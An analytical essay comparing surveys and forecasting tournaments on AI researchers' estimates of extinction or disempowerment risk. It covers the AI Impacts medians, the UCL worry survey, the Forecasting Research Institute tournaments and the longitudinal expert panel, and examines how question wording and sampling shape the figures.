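| Extremely bad impact, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad impact, mean | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad impact 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome, any cause, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction-level outcome, loss of control, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

Answers to the two questions that mention extinction-level outcomes directly hardly changed, and the any-cause mean rose slightly, so the fall from 14% to 9% is weak evidence that researchers became less afraid of extinction. Those two questions had only 149 and 162 answers in 2022, so each of the 2022 means could be off by three or four points. But if fear of extinction had fallen by a third, at least one of the two means would probably have fallen noticeably.

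Grace and colleagues also found that the mean for extremely good outcomes fell. Respondents in 2023 seem to have shifted probability from both ends of the five-way scale towards the middle, which is different from becoming less worried about the worst case. The higher survey completion rate, 95% in 2023 compared with 73% in 2022, may have contributed to this shift.

The constant median of 5% is also weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks, because when people answer in round numbers, many answers can change without changing the median. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median stayed the same. If that share had been just over 50% in 2022, the median would have been 10%.

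AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026. The survey's latest published answers were therefore from October 2023, before most of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming.

### How much of the 5% is extinction?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines about the survey results as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. None of the four questions supports that claim, because none is about extinction alone.

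AI Impacts concedes the point and adds that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their free-text answers, and in AI Impacts' experience researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction. This evidence is anecdotal, but the survey offers nothing better. Grace and colleagues argue that most respondents who answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes probably had extinction or disempowerment in mind, not some lesser disaster, because the median answer was so close to the median for extinction-level outcomes. They may be right, although the gap between the means is evidence against it. Their argument also doesn't show how respondents divided the probability between extinction and disempowerment.

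An answer of 5% could imply different chances of extinction, depending on how the respondent divides it between extinction and permanent disempowerment. Redwood Research estimates that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. A respondent who agreed and saw takeover as the only danger would mean a 1.25% chance of extinction. Another who thought that any AI able to permanently disempower humanity would also kill everyone would mean a 5% chance of extinction.

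AI Impacts deliberately chose wording that covers both extinction and disempowerment, because it wanted to include every future that amounts to the end of humanity. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing such futures may not need separate estimates for the two. But when others shorten the phrase to "extinction", readers may mistake the combined estimate for the probability of extinction alone. They may also worry about the wrong causes, since AI Impacts notes that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

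The shortening also occurs in sources more careful than headlines. Grey and Segerie write in their textbook that AI researchers in 2023 estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The figure is accurate, but the description omits disempowerment, and the median of the same 655 answers was 5%. A reader who saw "5%" in a newspaper and "14.4%" in the textbook might not realize that both could come from the same survey question.

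### Could "5%" mean one in a million?

People who rarely use probabilities may type 5% when all they mean is "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) that makes this possibility hard to ignore. The participants were college graduates with no special knowledge of AI. Before estimating the risk, some of them saw examples of known odds:

- a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails
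- a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime
- a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States

They then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median for AI causing human extinction before 2100 was 1 in 30 million, which is lower by a factor of almost a million than the answers the researchers got by asking for a percentage. If AI researchers' answers fell by a full factor of a million, 5% would become 1 in 20 million.

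The experiment changed both the format of the answer and the examples. The format probably has some effect of its own. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore choose a larger X to avoid sounding alarmed. But it is hard to believe that this alone accounts for a factor of almost a million.

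The examples are a more likely explanation. They include nothing between the odds of a coin toss and those of a lightning strike, so a participant who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" has only two very small numbers for comparison. The resulting answer of 1 in 30 million is also peculiar. Taken literally, it means that AI is a third as likely to wipe out humanity this century as a given baby is to become president, and justifying that would take remarkable confidence about the future of technology. Percentages pull people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and these examples pulled them towards the odds of a lightning strike, so neither version of the question shows what people believed before they were asked.

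AI Impacts gives several reasons to think its respondents meant the numbers they entered. A person whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and these are unlikely to be failed attempts to express a tiny number. As far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has appeared in only one experiment, whose participants had less mathematical training than AI researchers. And if thinking about unlikely events lowered estimates, the respondents who had thought most about advanced AI should have given the lowest figures. But their median for an extinction-level outcome was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

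The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to respondents who have a precise, tiny estimate and round it badly. Respondents more likely have no estimate, just a feeling that extinction is improbable but worth taking seriously, and 5% is a natural way to express that feeling as a percentage.

The comparison between people who had thought more and less about AI doesn't settle the matter either. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think a lot about AI because they are already worried. In an appendix, they also report a larger gap on the five-way question, where 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table in the same appendix lists a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. At least one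 of the tables must be wrong, so the 9% and 5% medians are safer evidence.

The high answers are AI Impacts' best defence. On the any-cause question, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%, so together they contributed less than 5.3 points to the mean of 16.2%. If they all really meant zero, the mean would still be above 10%, but the median would drop to zero.

So the experiment casts much more doubt on the claim that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% than on the claim that nearly half of them put it at 10% or more. The second claim can hold even if AI Impacts' respondents are bad with small numbers, as long as those who answered 10%, 20% or 50% didn't actually believe the risk was close to zero.

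A better test would be fairly easy to run, since the survey already assigns different wordings at random. Half of the respondents could answer in percentages and half as "1 in X", with examples that include moderate risks, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the two groups still differed by a factor of thousands, the 5% estimate would be close to useless.

### Answers from people who have hardly thought about it

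Respondents also reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest option, "very little", came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". The next, "a little", meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, which was for people with a particular interest in the subject.

Among those who chose one of the two lowest options, the median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole group. AI Impacts uses this to show that the headline figure doesn't depend on enthusiasts for AI safety, and it is good evidence for that. But it's unclear what these answers measure, since a researcher who can't remember thinking about the subject probably just made up a number during the 16-minute survey.

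The same 5% figure appeared in all three surveys, among researchers in universities and in industry, and with and without a 100-year limit. Grace and colleagues take this agreement as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. The same agreement would also appear if people tend to answer 5% when something seems unlikely but too serious to dismiss. Both explanations can be true, because people who answer 5% for that reason are still giving a probability above zero.

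Respondents might give better estimates if they knew the arguments about the risk, even if they hadn't thought about them for long, but many may not know them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts and found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. They can still know useful things, such as how reliably current methods make a system do what its designers want. But estimating the risk of human extinction also requires judgments about politics, economics and military technology, and a publication record in machine learning doesn't show that someone understands those subjects.

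After reading a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Similarly, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due to a large extent, or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one.

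These answers are compatible with believing in a 5% risk. A person can accept that chance for the sake of cures and prosperity, or think the public worries about the wrong dangers. But the answers suggest that many respondents don't hold the 5% estimate firmly enough for it to shape their other opinions about AI.

AI Impacts argues that even rough guesses are worth collecting, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey is strong evidence against that claim, since if it were true, nearly everyone would have answered close to zero. When a decision depends on the size of the risk, AI Impacts recommends doing a more dedicated analysis rather than relying on the survey's exact numbers.

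## Other surveys of AI researchers

Surveys by other teams neither confirm nor refute the 5% median that Grace and colleagues found, because most didn't ask for a probability. A 2019 survey with a similar question found a median of 2%. A larger survey in 2024 asked researchers to name their main worry about AI, and about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. That 3% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared with the 5%, which is the middle respondent's probability estimate.

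### Two older surveys

In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level machines was 2%.

The AI Impacts median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The 2% median in 2019 more likely reflects a difference in who replied than a temporary drop in researchers' concern. Most answers are round numbers, so a modest difference in respondents can move the median from 5% to 2%. "A few per cent" therefore describes the typical answer better than a fixed 5%.

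In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues polled 480 researchers in computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Thirty-six percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

"Plausible" is a vague word for a survey question. One person might call a 1% chance plausible, while another might reserve the word for 20% or more. In the same year, 48% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, which would be worse than most nuclear wars. They were assuming that HLMI would exist, and the outcome could come at any time, both of which should raise their answers. But the comparison also suggests that some people who would give an event a 10% chance wouldn't call it plausible.

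The news site Improve the News lost this vagueness when it reported the result under the title *Survey: 36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe*. A researcher can find a catastrophe plausible without fearing it much.

### What worries researchers most

The 3% figure, which Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* in April 2026, comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team used arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review, to collect the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024, about 50% more than AI Impacts had in 2023.

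This population is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, which consists of authors at six leading venues. It includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Still, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 71% had a doctorate. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents typed whatever they liked, and 3,718 of them wrote something. One member of the team sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then revised the scheme and ended up with 51, and an answer could go into as many as three of them. Here are the four most common worries, with several others that bear on extinction or on how seriously researchers take it:

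| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. That share is not unusually low, since even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the answers. Existential risk came up about as often as inequality (3.8%) or the concentration of power in a few companies (3.9%), and figures this low don't mean that AI researchers are indifferent to these issues.

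The categories also split up what AI Impacts asked about as a single event. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. In the AI Impacts survey that is an extinction-level outcome, but here it went under disempowerment and not existential risk. Another wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team filed this under safety. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a term the survey left undefined.)

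A more generous count would add together existential risk, disempowerment, alignment and control, advanced AI, and unspecified safety:

3.4 + 1.0 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 = 12.0%

This is an upper limit for the five categories, because some answers may be in more than one of them. The lower limit is 4.0%, the size of the largest category. Some of these answers have little to do with extinction, since a concern about alignment can be about whether a hospital's software serves patients' interests. But a few relevant answers are probably in other categories. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the respondents who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant. The others could have meant anything from cheating in exams to building a biological weapon.

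Karanam did most of the sorting, and she warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about alignment and control. But she also answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far. The survey shows that, even on the generous count, most researchers' main worry is something other than losing control of advanced AI. But because the question allowed only one answer, it can't show whether they are concerned about extinction at all.

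### Why the 3% and the 5% can both be right

A researcher might give an extinction-level outcome a 5% chance and still name fake videos as her biggest worry about AI, because she is almost certain they will disrupt elections within a few years. If a hundred researchers all answered this way, their median probability for an extinction-level outcome would be 5%, but none would have named existential risk as their biggest worry.

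The reverse can happen too. Her colleague thinks the chance is 0.5%, but he names it as his main worry because he can't imagine anything worse than the end of humanity. A hundred people like him would all name existential risk, yet their median estimate would be 0.5%, a tenth of hers. To infer a probability from a ranking, we would need to know how each person weighs a harm's size against its likelihood and timing.

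Real researchers do seem to resemble the woman in the example. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about both probabilities and concerns, and more than half of the respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same respondents gave a median probability of 5% for an extinction-level outcome. So the UCL team need not have surveyed a less worried group of researchers.

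If the whole 5% referred to extinction, it would amount to about 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Someone who ranked worries by expected deaths would put that far above biased algorithms or bad customer service. Given the 3% figure, most researchers evidently don't rank worries this way, or don't take their own 5% literally, or both. Not taking the 5% literally fits the other signs that many respondents to the AI Impacts survey had not thought much about their answers.

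Researchers' expectations of AI affect what they fear about it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Even among those who thought it inevitable, only about 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This makes sense, because people who doubt that AGI will ever exist have little reason to worry about it. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

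O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Most of the respondents' common worries concern what people will do with AI, which supports this conclusion. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with half of the respondents thinking AGI is inevitable. Those respondents may have had a modest idea of AGI in mind, or expected it to arrive so late that they worried more about nearer problems.

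The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its members a narrower question for a report published in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of the 475 who responded thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't contradict the 51%, because someone can expect AGI to come from a method that nobody has invented yet. The AAAI result doesn't include a date for AGI or a probability of disaster, so it can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts figures.

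### A dispute about method

The two teams have criticised each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and excludes other ideas of what counts as a risk.

Grace and colleagues largely accept the first point. The complaint about hiding disagreement is weaker, because they publish the spread of probabilities along with the median, and the spread shows disagreement quite well. They also asked about misinformation, inequality and other harms unrelated to extinction. Their survey can't show which risks researchers think of unprompted, and the open question is better for that.

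AI Impacts replies that its own methods were stronger in most respects. Apart from the response rate, it points out that the UCL team seems to have excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. The numbers bear this out: 5,318 people finished and 4,260 remained in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. It seems odd that a thousand people would complete a survey without consenting to it, but the exclusions can't overturn the main result. Suppose, absurdly, that all 1,058 of the missing people had named existential risk:

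(126 + 1,058) / (3,718 + 1,058) ≈ 25%

Three-quarters of the answers would still have left it out.

The two teams' questions serve different purposes. A government could learn a lot from the list of worries when deciding which problems to discuss with researchers. To decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster, it would need at least a rough estimate of the disaster's probability.

### Are researchers still optimists?

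Most of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 were optimists. The UCL survey found at least as much optimism a year later, when 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks and only 9% thought that the risks were greater. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, adds that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

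Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a study published in 2025, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were mainly positive, and just under 10% were sceptical. Only 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. This supports AI Impacts' finding, from quite different questions, that researchers are often both worried and optimistic about AI.

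Later surveys found less optimism. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of 1,013 AI experts had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares this with a new survey of people who work with AI and language technologies, of whom only 33% had a favourable view. Most experts in Pew's survey expected AI to be good for the economy and for medical care, but the newer survey found no specific area of life in which a majority of practitioners expected an overall benefit.

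The fall from 56% to 33% may not reflect a change of opinion, because Pew's "AI experts" and the practitioners in the 2026 survey come from different populations. Neither group is a random sample of the authors whom AI Impacts contacts. A less favourable view of AI also doesn't imply a higher estimate of extinction risk. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both surveys, and someone could view AI less favourably for that reason alone.

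### How fast researchers want AI to develop

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents said faster progress would make them most optimistic, 35% said slower progress, and 27% said the pace at the time.

The UCL team asked in 2024 whether people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 29% agreed and about four in ten disagreed. People who are happy with the current pace can reject "as quickly as possible", and so can those who want progress to be somewhat faster but not reckless, so the result doesn't show that support for slowing down rose from 35% to 40%. It is what we might expect if opinion hadn't changed.

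When the AAAI asked its members to choose between two goals, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. This shows caution about aims but doesn't show support for a slower pace, because a company could race to build systems with that balance.

By November 2026, more AI researchers seemed to favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, which a small number of companies build. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned held this view. That would be up more than 15 percentage points from the 35% in 2023.

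Some of that increase may come from the change of subject. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, which includes better medical imaging and translation as well as the largest models. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging but a halt to the race between the leading companies might have chosen "faster" in 2023 and would now count among those who want to slow down or stop, without having changed their mind. The pace that would make someone optimistic can also differ from the policy they favour. A person might feel better about the future if progress slowed but oppose any attempt to slow it, for instance because they expect other countries to carry on.

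Given those differences, "more than half" is weak evidence of how far opinion has shifted, but somewhat better evidence that slowing the most advanced AI is no longer a fringe position among researchers. Even in 2023, more than a third preferred slower progress, which made it hard to believe that only a few campaigners wanted a slowdown.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

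A petition doesn't measure what share of employees agree, because people who disagree don't sign. The signers of this one also ask for the means to slow down, not for an actual slowdown, so an employee who wants AI to advance at full speed for now could sign it as a precaution.

### The missing 2024 results

Asking the same kind of respondents the 2023 questions again would give a much cleaner comparison. AI Impacts' unpublished 2024 survey would do this, because AI Impacts hardly changes its questions from year to year. The results would show whether the HLMI forecast kept moving earlier and whether the median stayed at 5% for a fourth time. The UCL survey is from the same year, so readers could also compare the two surveys' probabilities and worries without allowing for a year of AI progress.

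In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for recent surveys with results similar to the 5% (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. When Sarma and colleagues listed the field's major surveys in April 2026, the latest from AI Impacts was still the 2023 survey. The 2024 survey has therefore produced no published forecasts for human-level AI or estimates of extinction risk.

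## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels found

The AI Impacts survey took researchers about 16 minutes and paid them the same however careful their answers were. Forecasting tournaments have fewer participants, who do much more work. The organisers choose the participants, reward good forecasts, ask for written reasons, and have people argue with those who disagree before revising their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such tournament on existential risk. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

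### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who helped write up the AI results, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting competition funded by a US intelligence research agency. The experts worked on particular threats, such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, or on existential risk in general.

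The participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. They went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, to discuss the questions and revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
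4. Each merged team read another team's summary of its forecasts and arguments, then made its final changes.

On questions that events would settle within a few years, the organisers rewarded accuracy. Tournaments do this with a scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy. A standard one is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is q but answers p expects a score of

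q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so the best she can do is make (p − q)² zero by answering q.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009, on a scale that runs to 1. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to receive a reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions about the distant future, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer. If most participants are trying to get the answer right, an accurate prediction of the group's answer is often close to the truth. But participants who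 predict the group's answer correctly get the same reward even if the whole group is wrong.

The participants were volunteers. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to express interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Experts who answer such a notice probably think about extinction more than the average AI researcher.

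### What the groups estimated

| Group | Median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The forecasts are less precise than their decimals suggest. When a group has an even number of members, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, so middle answers of 0.25% and 0.5% would give a median of 0.38% after rounding.

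The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. Even if specialists exaggerate the importance of their own subject, that can't be the whole explanation, because the nuclear and biological experts, who have no professional stake in AI risk, gave a figure five times the superforecasters'. Like the AI experts, though, they study disasters professionally.

The organisers also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For 2100, Hadshar gives medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often it expects such a catastrophe to finish humanity off:

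0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%

3 / 12 = 25%

(It is rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.) These two results are fairly close, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI will ever kill people on that scale, and much less of it is about whether anyone would survive if it did.

### Why debate changed so little

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would combine into a shared estimate, but this did not happen. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved" the other in four months, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

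Karger and colleagues say that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who carefully weighed evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern could also arise without bias, since someone who thinks the danger will come from systems far more capable than those of 2022 should give ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones.

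In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the other group were people very concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

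The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The organisers wanted cruxes that would be settled by 2030, so that both sides could see the same evidence. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was about things they could not expect to observe by 2030.

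The gap was much smaller when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics still saw risks in advanced AI, but they expected it to take longer to surpass humans by a wide margin, thought it less likely to develop goals that would lead to extinction, thought it would have more trouble killing everyone, and trusted society more to respond in time. Asking for a p(doom) without the 2100 deadline might therefore have shown much less disagreement.

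This project's definition of catastrophe also lowers its figures. It covers only extinction and a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy wouldn't count, although many people who worry about AI would call it doom.

### What happened to the short-run forecasts

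By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions (172 in all, by the institute's count), and both groups had been too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high-school students:

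| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of only 8.6%, but that was almost four times the superforecasters' figure. All four outcomes depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so it is fairer to treat them as a single surprise that favours the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

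Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group was cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is some reason to prefer a group's median to any one member's opinion.

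### Should the misses lower trust in the extinction figures?

People who underestimate the speed of AI progress may also underestimate the danger. If powerful AI arrives decades sooner than they expected, more of the risk falls before 2100 and society has less time to prepare. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

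A rough calculation shows how large the correction might be. Leaving aside disasters that don't require AGI, the chance of extinction by 2100 is the chance that AGI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Suppose the superforecasters thought AGI was only 40% likely by 2100 and should have said 80%. Correcting this would double their extinction figure from 0.38% to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%.

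Faster progress could also make AGI more dangerous once it exists. The median expert on the institute's newer panel thinks a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress up to 2030 as with slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%. The factor of five already includes the effect of AI arriving sooner, so applying the doubling as well would count that effect twice. The correction is generous because it assumes that the superforecasters expected the slowest scenario and that the fastest one came true.

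The institute's analysis found that participants who did well on the short-run questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did badly, which is a reason not to revise the figures. But so many of the questions were about other subjects that this is a weak test of whether people who understand AI better worry more. A stronger objection to raising the estimates is that rapid progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI systems will want to harm people, or that society will fail to stop them. The follow-up project found that those beliefs account for much of the disagreement. Any argument for raising estimates because the progress was surprising also applies to both groups, since the experts were surprised too.

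The misses justify trusting the 0.38% estimate less, and any correction should be upwards. A correction might bring the superforecasters' estimate close to that of the tournament's AI experts, but it can't plausibly raise it to the concerned group's 20%. Ezra Karger, who led the research, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the experts and the accurate forecasters "might both be wrong", and that the estimates are useful as a starting point for others to explain why they disagree.

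### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members answer new questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Because the same people come back, it can show who changes their mind, which a series of separate surveys can't. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on the first three rounds, or waves, which drew 339 experts:

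- 119 work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks
- 76 are computer scientists
- 76 work in the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 are economists

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions as the experts. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation and can win prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

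People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving these respondents' answers less weight, and the main results barely changed.

The median expert expects AI to spread quickly:

| Measure | Starting level | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | not asked |
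| US electricity that goes to AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% | not asked |
| Sales of new US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 0% | 5% | 25% |

These are large changes, but much smaller than those the heads of AI companies were predicting at the time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

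Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the spread in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest from differences between the experts' central forecasts. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty. The experts' professions explain almost none of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between the four groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

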